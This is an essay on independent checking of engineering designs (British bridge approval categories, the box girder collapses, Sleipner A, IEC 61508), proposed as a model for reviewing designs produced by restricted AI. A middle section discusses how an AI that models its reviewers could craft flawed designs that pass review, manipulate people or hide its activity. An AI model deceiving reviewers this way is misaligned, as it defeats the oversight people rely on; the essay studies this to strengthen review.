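# Independent design checking in structural and safety-critical engineering as a model for reviewing AI designs

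## What a design check is, and why it matters for restricted AI

In an independent design check, someone who did not produce an engineering design examines it before anyone builds from it. In the strict form, the examiner works out the important results from scratch instead of reading through the designer's calculations. Engineers rely on such checks where a failure could kill many people, as with bridges, dams, large buildings, aircraft and nuclear plants. The practice may also matter for artificial intelligence, because some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that would work only on technical problems and know nothing about people. Such a system would produce designs, and someone would have to check them before people decided whether to build them.

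A design check involves three parties. The designer produces the design. The checker, who took no part in producing it, examines it. The project needs the approving authority's acceptance before anyone may build or use what was designed.

### One bridge from brief to opening

Suppose a road authority wants to carry a local road over a motorway on a single sixty-metre span. In Britain the project would follow National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded by a later edition), the procedure for structures on motorways and trunk roads. The authority writes a brief. The designer, usually a firm of consulting engineers, then writes an options report comparing the realistic kinds of bridge on cost, durability, risk and ease of construction.

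The designer then writes up the chosen scheme as an Approval in Principle. Before detailed design begins, this document fixes the loads, the standards, the methods of analysis, and any assumptions about how the contractor will build the bridge. If a span is longer than fifty metres, a checker from a separate organisation must agree to the document before it goes to the approving authority. The authority signs it or sends it back. It does not want the calculations and will not review them if the designer encloses them.

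The designer then calculates and draws, and the checker analyses the bridge with a separate mathematical model, often at the same time. They may compare results but may not exchange calculation sheets, and if they cannot settle a disagreement they must tell the authority at once. When both have finished, each signs a certificate. The Government of Bermuda's *Annex H Sample Independent Check Certificates* gives the wording for the replacement of Longbird Bridge. The signatory certifies that they used "reasonable professional skill and care" to check the bridge against the dated Approval in Principle, and that the construction drawings and reinforcing bar schedules translate the design accurately. The form has space for the number of every drawing.

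Building may not start until the authority has accepted the certificates. If the contractor's method of erection would leave stresses in the bridge that the designer did not anticipate, the changes go back to the authority as an addendum. Once the bridge is built, the contractor and an independent works examiner sign a further certificate that it matches the documents, and the bridge stays closed to the public until the authority accepts that too. None of these acceptances relieves the designer or the checker of responsibility for the work. However, *Adding confidence and reducing risk* (2007), a conference paper on independent checking, limits the checker's responsibility to the design, which is all the certificate covers, because a checker who did not supervise the site cannot vouch for what the contractor built.

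### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Most of the checker's work comes down to two quantities. Demand is the load a part must carry, and capacity is the load it can carry. The safety factor is the margin between them, in its simplest form capacity divided by demand, so a steel hanger that can hold 150 tonnes and has to hold 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. Modern codes usually split the margin in two. The designer multiplies the demand by one factor, in case the loads turn out heavier than expected, and divides the capacity by another, in case the material turns out weaker, and must then show that

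load factor × demand ≤ capacity ÷ material factor.

With factors of, say, 1.35 and 1.1, the hanger passes narrowly, with a factored load of 135 tonnes against a limit of 136. If the designer has forgotten five tonnes of road surfacing, the correct factored load is about 142 tonnes and the hanger fails. A checker who starts again from the drawings has a good chance of noticing the omission.

The same checker is much less likely to find an error in the specification, the written statement of what the design must and must not do. For a British bridge, the Approval in Principle and the standards it lists largely serve as the specification. If their figure for the weight of future lorries is too low, the designer and checker will both work correctly from it and certify a weak bridge. Engineers often use "verification" for checking that a design meets its specification and "validation" for checking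 that the specification is right. The British procedure gives most of the verification to the checker and most of the validation to the approving authority, but the checker also signs the Approval in Principle and must report anything in it that seems to need changing.

Design intent is how the designer meant the thing to work, including details that the specification and drawings leave out. For example, a certain bearing may have to slide freely, or a prop may have to stay in place until the concrete has hardened. Builders who do not know the intent can undermine it with a change that looks minor, as happened before the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell in 1981. If the designer is human, this problem is fairly simple to fix, because the checker can call and ask what was intended.

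### Why Britain made the check compulsory

Britain adopted independent checking for major bridges in the 1970s. Dams and nuclear installations had been independently checked before then, but *Adding confidence and reducing risk* describes none of that earlier checking as equally rigorous. The change followed a run of failures in steel box girder bridges, which are built from hollow beams of thin welded plates. A thin plate in compression buckles, or bows sideways, well before the steel itself gives way, so ribs called stiffeners have to hold it straight. During the 1960s engineers designed very long, slender bridges of this type. According to *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* (2018), they often used old codes that nobody had reviewed or updated for structures of that scale.

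Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* describes how the bridges failed, all during construction. On the warm afternoon of 6 November 1969, builders in Vienna joined the two arms of the Fourth Danube Bridge in the middle of the river. They had planned to lower the inner supports afterwards, which would have relieved the bridge, but put that off until the next day. As the steel cooled that evening, the lower plates went into compression and the bridge buckled in three places, though it did not fall. On 2 June 1970, a 61-metre arm of the bridge at Milford Haven in Wales buckled over its support, killing four people. The cause was a diaphragm, a plate across the inside of the box, that had too little stiffening. On 10 November 1971, an unfinished span over the Rhine at Koblenz in West Germany buckled halfway along its length. The designers had presumably stiffened that point least because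 it would have carried almost no bending in the completed bridge. Engineers Ireland counts thirteen dead at Koblenz; Firth's *Learning from history*, an article for Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, counts twelve.

The worst collapse was at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, on 15 October 1970. Its designer, the British firm Freeman, Fox & Partners, had also designed the bridge that collapsed at Milford Haven in Wales. The firm described the Welsh collapse as a once-in-a-lifetime event, but strengthened the Melbourne bridge after it. The contractor in Melbourne was building each steel span as two half-width strips, which it lifted fifty metres and joined in the air. On the west span the strips failed to meet by 115 millimetres. To close the gap, the crew loaded one strip with 51 tonnes of concrete blocks, and the extra load buckled the upper plates. A month later, workers tried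 to let the plates slide flat by taking bolts out of a joint. Each bolt they removed reduced the capacity of the span, which was still carrying the blocks. After they had removed 37 bolts, the span collapsed and killed 35 people. *Contractual lessons II* (Charrett, 2009) records that a Royal Commission of a judge and two civil engineers sat for 80 days and heard 52 witnesses. Among other things, the Commission criticised the construction contract, which purported to impose liability on people who were not parties to it.

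Three weeks after the Melbourne collapse, and a year before the one at Koblenz, the British government announced a technical committee on the design and erection of large box-girder bridges, chaired by the scientist Alec Merrison. Its terms of reference included drawing up interim rules for bridge engineers, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1970). When the minister, Peter Walker, received the interim report in July 1971, he partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others until engineers had re-appraised the designs against the new rules (Hansard, 1971). The same record shows that the office responsible for each design did the re-appraisal, with extra help where appropriate, so designers mostly went back over their own work during the emergency. By December 1972, 56 of the bridges were fully open and 19 still had traffic restrictions while they waited for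 strengthening, according to Hansard (1972).

The committee's final report followed in 1973. According to Firth, it recommended four procedures: an independent check of the permanent design; an independent check of the contractor's erection method and temporary works; a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor; and enough qualified site supervisors from both. Merrison remarked that no code or contract could guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", but that one could do a great deal to discourage them.

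The Ministry of Transport turned this into the procedure for road bridges that the sixty-metre bridge went through. According to National Highways, the ministry would continue to examine design criteria and methods but not computations. It would also require a certificate of independent check, and all but minor structures would need an Approval in Principle. The requirement soon spread from box girders to every major or unusual bridge in the country.

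A check of the design alone might not have saved many of the four bridges. Engineers Ireland notes that the designers at Milford Haven did not understand how diaphragms behaved, and that the codes of the day reflected the same gap in understanding. A checker using those codes could easily have made the same mistake. At Melbourne, the fatal decisions were made on site, long after the design. The committee's new design rules addressed failures like Milford Haven's, and its recommendations on erection and supervision addressed failures like Melbourne's. The independent check was one part of a larger set of reforms, and it works best against errors that one competent engineer makes and another would not.

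### A designer that knows nothing about people

The case for restricted AI starts from a worry about checking an AI's work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine that engineers have built an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level, and want it to plan the mass transit of a new city. The engineers first run it in isolation on data from made-up cities. Its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. The engineers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

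Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the system contains a human model, meaning any model of what people want, approve of or do. Without one, a system can produce a plan that looks good mainly by producing a plan that is good. A human model gives the system knowledge of what reviewers approve of, and it may then be easier to compose a bad plan that looks good than a good plan. They compare this with a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The higher the pupil's mark, the less it reveals about what the pupil knows. In their terms, the human model raises the mutual information between the design and the review (how much one reveals about the other), which makes the audit less independent.

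Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes the size of the effect visible. If a share *g* of a system's designs is good, and the review accepts good designs with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, then the chance that an accepted design is good is

*ga* ÷ (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose half the designs are good and the review accepts 95% of those. If it also accepts 10% of the bad designs, about 90% of accepted designs are good. If the flaws happen to fall in the reviewers' blind spots, so that the review accepts 60% of the bad designs, that figure drops to about 61%, even though the reviewers are just as diligent.

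Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a flawed design and engineers adjust the system and try again, the cycle slowly selects for flaws that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers directly. Their second reason for the restriction is that the system may contain ordinary bugs. It would take little for a faulty system that understands people to manipulate them, hide its activity or find the loopholes they overlook, and the worst outcomes depend on the information in a human model.

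STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, turns the idea into a training plan. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it considers nothing outside that domain. Possible uses include protein folding and nanotechnology. The proposal concedes that the most capable systems of this kind would probably still develop aims that conflict with human interests, and that a model confined to its domain might create other models that are not confined to it. Today's general-purpose language models do not meet the training condition because they learn from human writing. Here, "restricted AI" means a system confined to a technical domain and built to have no model of people or of itself.

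The restriction has drawbacks. Somebody has to turn a vague human wish into a precise task that does not refer to people, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that explicit specifications usually leave out things we care about. Their own example of a transit system is hard to specify this way, because the system exists for human passengers and a description of the task will carry some information about them. Other researchers object that keeping the system ignorant of people may mean giving up the safeguard of human supervision of its reasoning during training, because it is likely to learn about people from that supervision.

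Both drawbacks make the review more important. A restricted AI that works as planned does not persuade anyone, run machinery or deal with the public. It affects the world mainly through the designs that people accept and build, so checking a design is the last easy chance to stop a harmful flaw. Engineers have a tested procedure for checking designs, but they developed it for designers who want the bridge to stand, can explain what they meant, and make mistakes that a colleague will recognise. Can a review built to catch the mistakes of honest engineers also catch harmful flaws in a restricted AI's designs?

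## Deciding how much checking a design needs and who may do it

Most road structures are far smaller than the sixty-metre bridge. Sending every culvert to an outside firm would be expensive and would occupy engineers who could be checking large bridges. Standards for Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the procedure that the sixty-metre bridge followed, therefore sorts designs into four categories. The category determines who may check the design, whether the designer needs an Approval in Principle, and which certificates the parties sign. Most highway authorities use this process, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*.

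### The four British categories

| Category | Who may check the design | Typical structures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Another engineer, who may be from the design team | Single spans under 5 m; walls retaining 1.5 m to 2.5 m of earth |
| 1 | Another engineer, who may be from the design team | Single spans from 5 m to just under 20 m, with a skew under 25°; walls retaining 2.5 m to 7 m |
| 2 | A separate team, which may be in the same organisation | Everything that fits no other category |
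| 3 | A team from a separate organisation, which the approving authority must accept | Any span over 50 m; walls retaining 14 m or more; complex or unusual structures |

Skew is how many degrees a bridge is off from crossing the road at a right angle. A high skew twists the deck and makes the forces in it harder to calculate.

Categories 0 and 1 are open only to designs that follow the published standards throughout. If the designer wants a departure, meaning a criterion that differs from the standards or falls outside them, the authority must review the design's category. It typically moves the design up to category 2, unless it judges that the departure has little or no effect on the structure. Category 0 designs need no Approval in Principle, and the authority may waive it in categories 1 and 2 if it would add nothing.

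Category 3 is for complex structures that need sophisticated analysis, and for any structure with at least one of fifteen listed features. Only a few of these features are about size. Several describe structures whose forces are hard to calculate, such as bridges with a skew above 45 degrees or with high redundancy, which means the load can take many routes to the ground. The list also includes difficult foundations, movable bridges, suspension systems and post-tensioned concrete.

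Two items on the list have more to do with what engineers can know: any "unconventional, novel or esoteric" aspect of the design, and any critical part that is hidden or difficult to inspect. Standards for Highways does not explain why it chose them, but the reasons are easy to guess. With a novel design, there are few earlier structures to show whether the usual assumptions hold. If the checker misses a mistake in a hidden part, later inspections may not reveal it before the part fails.

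The designer proposes the category and the authority agrees or changes it. The authority considers the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the structure's whole-life cost, and may set a higher or lower category than the thresholds suggest. A weakness of this arrangement is that designers are the first to decide how closely someone should examine their own designs. Anyone judging whether a review was done properly should therefore start with the category and the reasons for it.

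All the criteria concern the structure rather than its designer. An ordinary 18-metre span would fall into the same category whether an experienced engineer or an AI system designed it, unless the authority used its power to raise the category.

The procedure also covers temporary works, such as the props and frames that hold up an unfinished bridge. This matters because all four box girder collapses happened during construction. If temporary works could affect the permanent structure but not the public, they take the same category as the permanent structure. If they stand over, under or beside a place the public uses, they go into category 2 or 3. The authority can agree to a lower category where the risk is minor, but someone must record the reasoning. Contractors may follow their own rules only for works that cannot harm the client's property, outsiders or outsiders' property.

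The check largely excludes factory-made products. If a product carries a UKCA or CE mark, the manufacturer has declared that it complies with the product regulations. The authority may confirm that the declared performance is high enough and may control the installation, but it may not add its own requirements when the product is used as intended. So even in category 3, the designer and checker may both rely on a strength that neither has tested. If the declaration is wrong, they make a shared error, a mistake both make because they trust the same source.

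Checkers must also be competent. The leader of a check team has to be a chartered member of a relevant engineering institution, or the equivalent. The leader and a senior representative of the organisation both sign the certificate and state their qualifications on it. For category 3, the authority also considers whether the proposed checker has relevant experience. Specialists may examine separate parts of the structure, but one organisation must take responsibility for the whole check. Otherwise, two specialists could each assume the other had examined the joint between their parts.

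These categories come from the February 2025 edition of CG 300, which a newer edition had replaced by April 2026. The newer edition was probably part of a wider update, in which Standards for Highways amended 52 design documents, including CG 300, to match the version of National Highways' *Manual of Contract Documents for Highway Works (MCHW)* published on 30 September 2025. Standards for Highways links the change in CG 300 to the manual's documents on minor structures, which include lighting columns and noise barriers. That suggests the bridge thresholds have not changed, but anyone classifying a real bridge should confirm them in the current edition.

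### Classifying two bridges

Suppose a designer proposes a post-tensioned concrete footbridge with a single span of 52 metres over a motorway. Builders post-tension concrete by running steel cables called tendons through ducts in it and pulling them tight once the concrete has hardened. This squeezes the concrete and stops it from cracking under load. The footbridge at Florida International University that collapsed in 2018 was also post-tensioned.

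The footbridge is in category 3 because its span exceeds 50 metres. Moving the supports inwards to shorten the span to 49 metres would not avoid an outside check, because post-tensioned concrete is on the list in its own right. The tendons are probably also critical parts that are difficult to inspect, which would be enough by itself. Standards for Highways, in guidance on existing bridges of this type, warns that dangerous defects are typically hidden and may lead to brittle failure, where the bridge can break without first sagging or cracking visibly. To reach category 2, the designer would have to shorten the span and also choose another form of construction, such as plain steel girders.

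The footbridge needs as much checking as a bridge that carries lorries. Pedestrians weigh less, but the bridge would land on a motorway if it fell.

The second bridge carries a minor road on a single span of 18 metres. It crosses at nearly a right angle, is simply supported at each end, and follows the published standards with no departures. It is in category 1 because its span is between 5 and 20 metres and its skew is under 25 degrees. Another engineer from the same team may check it. Thousands of bridges like it are in use, the calculations are routine, and an inspector can see most of the parts that matter.

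Small changes to this bridge would put it in a different category. With a skew of 30 degrees, it would move from category 1 to category 2, where a separate team has to check it. A skew of 50 degrees would move it to category 3, and so would using post-tensioned concrete, even though the bridge is about a third as long as the footbridge.

### Independence of organisation, money and method

The categories mostly set how separate the checker's organisation must be from the designer's, but a checker can have this kind of independence and still lack the others.

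**Organisation** concerns whom the checker answers to. An engineer who checks a colleague's work may have the same manager and deadline, and may find it awkward to tell a senior colleague that the foundation design is wrong. A checker in another firm has less reason to keep quiet about errors.

**Money** concerns who chooses and pays the checker. A small consultancy that gets most of its checking work from one large design firm has its own managers and offices, but it can still lose that firm's business if it raises too many objections.

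**Method** concerns how the checker reaches an answer. Two unconnected firms can make the same mistake if they use the same faulty program or copy the same wrong figure for soil strength. A checker who uses a different model and different software is more likely to notice the mistake.

In a category 3 check, the checker comes from a different organisation than the designer and builds a separate model, which makes their methods partly independent. Standards for Highways allows but does not require the two teams to use different methods of analysis. Each team is responsible for making sure that its programs are accurate and suitable, but the checking rules do not prevent both from using the same program.

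The procedure does least to prevent money from influencing the check. The designer proposes the checker, and the rules on checking do not specify who pays for the work. The authority can reject a firm that lacks experience, but it would have trouble recognizing that the designer had picked an experienced firm for being lenient.

### How other schemes choose the checker

German states formally recognise individual engineers as checking engineers, or *Prüfingenieure*. Under the model ordinance, which the states adapt, a candidate needs at least ten years of relevant experience and must satisfy an examining board. Recognition covers a specialism such as concrete, metal or timber. The building authority normally commissions the check, and a public scale sets the fee according to the building's value and the difficulty of its structure. A checking engineer therefore cannot win work by offering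 a low price, and has little to gain from pleasing the designer. Checking engineers may not check a project in which they or their staff have already taken part. For some buildings, some states let the owner commission a similarly qualified expert instead, which weakens the checker's independence.

The German scheme is less strict about method. The checking engineer receives the designer's calculations and decides how much to redo. An experienced engineer will usually make separate calculations for the important parts, but reading the designer's reasoning first may make it harder to think of other ways the building could fail.

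In the United States, Criterion III of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires someone other than the original designer to verify the design, but that person may work for the same organisation. The verifier may review the design, repeat the calculations by an alternative or simplified method, or rely on a test. A test that replaces the other methods must put a prototype through the most adverse conditions in the design. NQA-1, the American industry's standard for nuclear quality assurance, lets the designer's supervisor verify the design if the supervisor did not dictate the design approach or supply the design's starting data, or if nobody else in the organisation is competent to do the work.

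An American firm may thus verify part of a reactor's safety system with its own staff, while a British firm needs an outsider to check a 52-metre footbridge. The contrast makes more sense given that the nuclear verifier is only one of several protections. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, review the plant's safety analysis before granting a licence, and sometimes run their own calculations. Criterion I of the same appendix also requires that people with quality assurance duties have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. This gives some protection against financial pressure, through rules about who reports to whom rather than by having an outsider pay the verifier.

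IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to the British categories. It covers systems such as the controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. Each safety function receives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how reliable it has to be. For a function that works continuously, the limit is about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1, and one in 100 million hours at level 4. Someone independent must then assess whether the system is safe enough:

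- At level 1, an independent person is sufficient.
- At level 2, the minimum is an independent person or an independent department.
- At level 3, it is an independent department or an independent organisation.
- At level 4, it must be an independent organisation.

At levels 2 and 3, the choice of assessor depends on the developers' experience and the design's complexity and novelty. The more independent assessor is the better choice if the developers have not built a similar system before, or if the design or technology is unusually new. CG 300 also takes account of novelty, but only IEC 61508 treats the developers' inexperience as a reason for a stricter check. A first-time designer of a routine product would therefore face a stricter check under IEC 61508 but not under the British thresholds.

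The word "organisation" means less here than in Britain. An independent organisation under IEC 61508 must be separate in its management and other resources, but a large company may be able to meet that requirement with a division of its own. The assessor also judges the evidence for the system's safety as a whole and does not have to recalculate anything by a separate method. (Aircraft software rules demand independence for particular verification tasks instead.)

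*Checking regime for permanent building works* (Dundar, 2026) gives guidance for the Institution of Structural Engineers on categories of checking for buildings in Britain, emphasising risk and proportionality. It covers consequence classes, reliability classes and design supervision levels, which are terms from Annex B of the 2002 edition of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design. Under the annex, designers may check their own work on a building whose failure would do little harm, such as a barn that people rarely enter. For houses and offices, someone else must check the design under the organisation's own procedure. For buildings such as grandstands and concert halls, where a failure could kill many people, the annex recommends a check by a different organisation.

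As an alternative to stricter checking, the annex also allows the designer of a high-consequence building to multiply the loads by a further 1.1. In the earlier example of a hanger carrying 100 tonnes, this would raise the factored load from 135 to 148.5 tonnes. A hanger designed for that load could carry the five tonnes of forgotten road surfacing, which bring the correct factored load to about 142 tonnes. But if the designer had forgotten twenty tonnes, the correct figure would be 162 tonnes and the hanger would still be too weak. The extra factor covers small errors of any kind, but not the large ones that a checker can find. According to the annex, measures such as better checking are normally preferable to the extra factor for high-consequence buildings.

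The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Organisation | Money | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 300, category 3 | Separate organisation | Not secured; the designer proposes the checker | Separate models and calculations, but possibly the same software |
| German checking engineer | Separate engineer with state recognition | Public fee scale; the authority usually commissions the check | The checker decides, with the designer's calculations in hand |
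| US nuclear, Criterion III | Different person; may be in the same organisation | Not secured by Criterion III; Criterion I gives some protection | Alternative calculation or test possible, but a review may be enough |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | Separate management and resources | Partly secured by the separate resources | Not secured |
| EN 1990, high consequence | Separate organisation | Not secured | Not secured |

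No scheme secures all three kinds. An authority could get closer by combining schemes, for example by choosing and paying the checker, as in Germany, and keeping the designer's calculations from the checker, as in Britain. The designer and checker could still rely on the same ground survey or design code. Requiring different software or a fresh survey would remove some of this overlap but cost more.

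### When a stricter check is worth the money

A stricter check is worth having when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the design contains a dangerous error that the ordinary check would miss, *q* the chance that the stricter check would find it, *L* the loss if the error remained, and *C* the extra cost of the stricter check, including any delay. The stricter check pays for itself if

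*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outside check of a small culvert would cost an extra £10,000 and that a failure would cost £500,000. The check is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2% chance of catching a dangerous error that the ordinary check would miss. Suppose also that an outside check of the 52-metre footbridge would cost an extra £80,000 and that a collapse onto the motorway would cost £40 million, including the value the authority puts on the deaths. This check costs eight times as much, but it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2% chance of catching such an error.

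The formula also helps explain the mixture of thresholds in category 3. A long span raises the loss, and an unusual design raises the chance of an error. Inspectors are less likely to find an error in a hidden part before it causes a collapse. *q* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because even an expensive check by an outside firm adds little if the firm makes the same wrong assumption as the designer.

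Much of the delay is avoidable. The designer can ask the authority for an early opinion on the category, so that the project team doesn't learn late that a separate organisation has to start again from the drawings. The authority can agree the principles for a large project in stages, and it can accept a single certificate for several similar structures in category 0 or 1.

The largest saving comes from letting the designer and checker work at the same time, but the checker may then spend weeks analysing a bridge that the designer is still altering. If the designer changes the depth of the deck halfway through, the checker may have to repeat most of the work, and by then both firms will be under pressure to finish.

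## Carrying out the check

The Approval in Principle prevents some of this rework, because the designer, checker and authority settle the main engineering choices before either firm starts its detailed calculations.

### Agreeing the criteria

Standards for Highways publishes a model form for the Approval in Principle. Under design criteria, the designer of the 52-metre footbridge would list the loads the bridge must carry. The form has separate lines for permanent loads, for wind, snow and temperature, for pedestrians, for accidents, and for loads during construction, so it is easy to see if the designer has forgotten one.

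Under structural analysis, the designer names the methods of calculation. Writing "software" or "spreadsheets" is not enough, because those are tools. The designer also states the assumptions behind the stiffness of each part and supplies a diagram of the idealised structure, the simplified version of the bridge that the engineers will analyse. The diagram might show the deck as a single line resting on two points, one of which can slide.

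The authority appraises the criteria, the methods and the ground investigation, and considers whether the project needs further studies. It does not review the calculations, so it will not catch a wrong formula that the checker has missed. In categories 2 and 3, it also does not receive the designer's record of which options they chose where the Eurocodes, the European design standards, allow more than one.

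The checker agrees to the diagram and the stiffness assumptions before building a separate model, and may carry a mistake in them into that model. If the diagram shows a bearing that slides and the real one will jam, both firms may calculate the same wrong forces. The checker's signature on the Approval in Principle therefore matters as much as the one on the final certificate. The approval lapses if construction has not begun within three years, and the authority must give fresh agreement to any departure from it.

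Dundar takes a similar approach to buildings, setting out what the checker should look at in the early, concept and detailed stages of design.

### Calculating separately and comparing

Clause 2.74 of the British procedure bans the exchange of calculation sheets and "similar analytical work". The checker builds a model of the bridge from the drawings, the Approval in Principle and the ground report, then applies the agreed loads and works out the forces in each part. The rule probably exists because people who have seen an answer tend to arrive at the same one.

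The teams can sensibly start by comparing the total force on the supports, which must equal the total load whatever method each team used. They can then compare the bending in the middle of the span, and after that the forces in smaller parts. Small differences are normal, since two models never simplify a bridge in the same way. The clause gives no percentage for an acceptable difference, so the engineers have to judge. They should find the cause of a large difference before either team changes its model, because otherwise the team with the right answer may adjust its model until it matches the wrong one.

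A bridge can be weak even if its calculations are correct, because someone may copy them wrongly. The checker therefore also compares the calculations with the drawings, the specification and the bar schedules, which list every reinforcing bar. If the calculations require 25-millimetre bars and the drawing shows the same number of 20-millimetre bars, the builders will follow the drawing, and the concrete will contain 36% less steel than it needs.

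If the checker thinks a change is necessary, it tells both the designer and the authority, which makes it harder for the designer to hide an awkward finding. When the two firms refer a dispute to the authority, it has to judge calculations it has not been following.

Before accepting the certificates, the authority can call both firms to a meeting to discuss their findings. Each certificate cites the Approval in Principle and its addenda by date, so a reader can tell which version the checker worked from.

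A signature can stand for very different amounts of work. On the certificate that accompanies IStructE's *Calculation models*, guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, the checker declares that the data are accurate and complete, that the methods are suitable and that the results fit the inputs. The certificate also distinguishes four levels of check:

- a review of the design process
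- spot checks on critical parts
- a basic check for failures that could bring the structure down
- a full check of every element

Anyone relying on such a certificate should look at the level before the signature.

### Three ways to check a beam

A checker can read through the designer's calculations, recalculate from scratch, or make an overview check, estimating the main results by hand with a few lines of arithmetic. The example of a single beam shows how these methods differ.

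Suppose the footbridge has a side walkway on a steel beam 10 metres long. The beam rests freely on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons (about two tonnes) per metre. To size the beam, the designer needs the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends it. The moment is greatest in the middle.

The total load is 200 kN, so each support pushes up with 100 kN. Measured from the middle of the beam, the left support pushes up at a distance of 5 metres, which gives 100 × 5 = 500 kNm. The load on the left half also comes to 100 kN. It pushes down at an average distance of 2.5 metres, which takes away 250 kNm and leaves 250 kNm. For any load *w* per metre and span *L*, the same steps give

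*wL*² ÷ 8.

Suppose the designer's spreadsheet uses *wL*² ÷ 12 by mistake and gives 167 kNm. Rerunning the spreadsheet gives the same figure, but a checker who works out the moment separately gets 250 kNm and knows that one of the two figures is wrong.

The mistake is serious because it uses up the entire safety margin. With the load factor of 1.35 and material factor of 1.1 used earlier, a beam designed for 167 kNm needs a capacity of only about 248 kNm, but the real load produces 250 kNm.

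Someone reading the designer's calculations could easily miss this error, because the arithmetic is correct and the formula does give the moment at the ends of a beam whose ends are held rigid. The reader would have to notice that the drawing shows ends that can turn. But reading also reveals the designer's reasons. If the designer has written "assume fixed ends", the reader can see where the 12 came from, whereas a separate calculation shows only that the answers differ.

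An overview check would also catch this error, since anyone who knows the rule for a simple beam can estimate 250 kNm in under a minute. Such a check would probably miss a 5% error or a weak bolt. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Control strategies for structural design* accepts hand calculators for rough checks but advises against them for final calculations, because people key in wrong numbers.

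These methods help little if everyone starts from the wrong load. Suppose the brief describes the walkway as access for maintenance, but the public will use it too, and a crowd would add 10 kN per metre. The designer now uses the right formula and gets 250 kNm, the checker gets the same answer, and both sign. With a full crowd, the moment would be 30 × 10² ÷ 8 = 375 kNm, but a beam designed for 250 kNm may have a capacity of only about 371 kNm. The crowd would overload the beam, and the two firms' agreement would have made everyone more confident that it was safe.

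The checker and the authority have the best chance of finding this error earlier, when they read the Approval in Principle and see nothing on the line for pedestrians. An engineer doing an overview check can also find it if they estimate the load from how people will use the walkway instead of taking it from the brief.

| Error | Reading the calculations | Recalculating from scratch | Overview check by hand |
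|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula in a spreadsheet | Possible, if the reader questions the formula | Very likely to find it | Likely, if the effect is large |
| Bad assumption that the designer wrote down | Likely | Only if the checker assumes something different | Possible |
| Part that the designer forgot to calculate | Unlikely, because the reader follows the designer's list | Likely, if the checker works from the drawings | Possible, if the part is important |
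| Small part that is slightly too weak | Possible | Likely, if the checker analyses that part | Unlikely |
| Load missing from the brief | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if the estimate starts from how people will use the structure |

These are judgements about what each method can find. Researchers have also tried to measure how often working engineers actually find such errors.

### Checking spreadsheets and software

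The faulty spreadsheet is a realistic example. According to the spreadsheet guidance in IStructE's *Calculation models*, 95% of structural engineers use spreadsheets regularly. Many spreadsheets begin as a quick tool for one project, and colleagues reuse them without a proper check. Reusing a spreadsheet makes each later project a little safer if the spreadsheet is correct, but it also repeats any error in all of them.

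IStructE advises the checker to ignore a spreadsheet's reputation and work from first principles where possible. The checker should follow the important formulas by hand, look for hidden rows and for numbers typed directly into formulas, and confirm that the file is the latest version. The checker should also try inputs with known answers, then extreme inputs the author may not have considered.

The mistake in the walkway beam calculation shows up only when a checker compares the moment with a known answer from another source. Doubling the load doubles the moment, and doubling the span quadruples it. An engineer would expect both results, but they occur whether the formula is *wL*² ÷ 12 or *wL*² ÷ 8.

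IStructE also explains why checking has had to become more formal. When engineers calculated by hand, the slow work gave them time to reconsider whether their model resembled the real structure. Computers removed most of that time. Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, therefore encourages engineers to form a clear conceptual model before opening the analysis software.

### The loss of Sleipner A

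On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger so that it could float the deck into place on top. The company had already built eleven bases of the same general type. About five metres short of the planned depth, a wall inside the base gave way and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The 22 people on board escaped, and the base sank in 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

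The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which rose above the rest as shafts. Where cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the full water pressure. The pressure created shear, a force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, which was greatest at the ends of each wall.

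The designers calculated the forces by finite element analysis. This method divides a structure into small blocks, and software computes the forces at certain points and estimates them in between. The result may be poor if the blocks are too few or badly shaped. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reports that the designers reduced the number of blocks in each tricell wall from six to four when they filled in the corners to shorten the wall. Some of the blocks were also skewed.

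The analysis underestimated the shear force at the ends of the walls by about 43% according to Wackers, about 45% according to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), and 47% according to a summary of the investigation by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. At 45%, the true force was about 1.8 times the calculated one.

Because the figure was so low, the designers left out stirrups at the height where the wall later failed. Stirrups are steel links that run through the thickness of a wall and help it resist shear. The bars across the corner were also too short. The wall had to hold 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105 metres, but it failed at about 65. Collins and colleagues calculated that stirrups higher up the wall, or corner bars half a metre longer, would have let it resist about 20 metres more. Either change would probably have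 got the base through the operation, but with much less margin than its designers intended.

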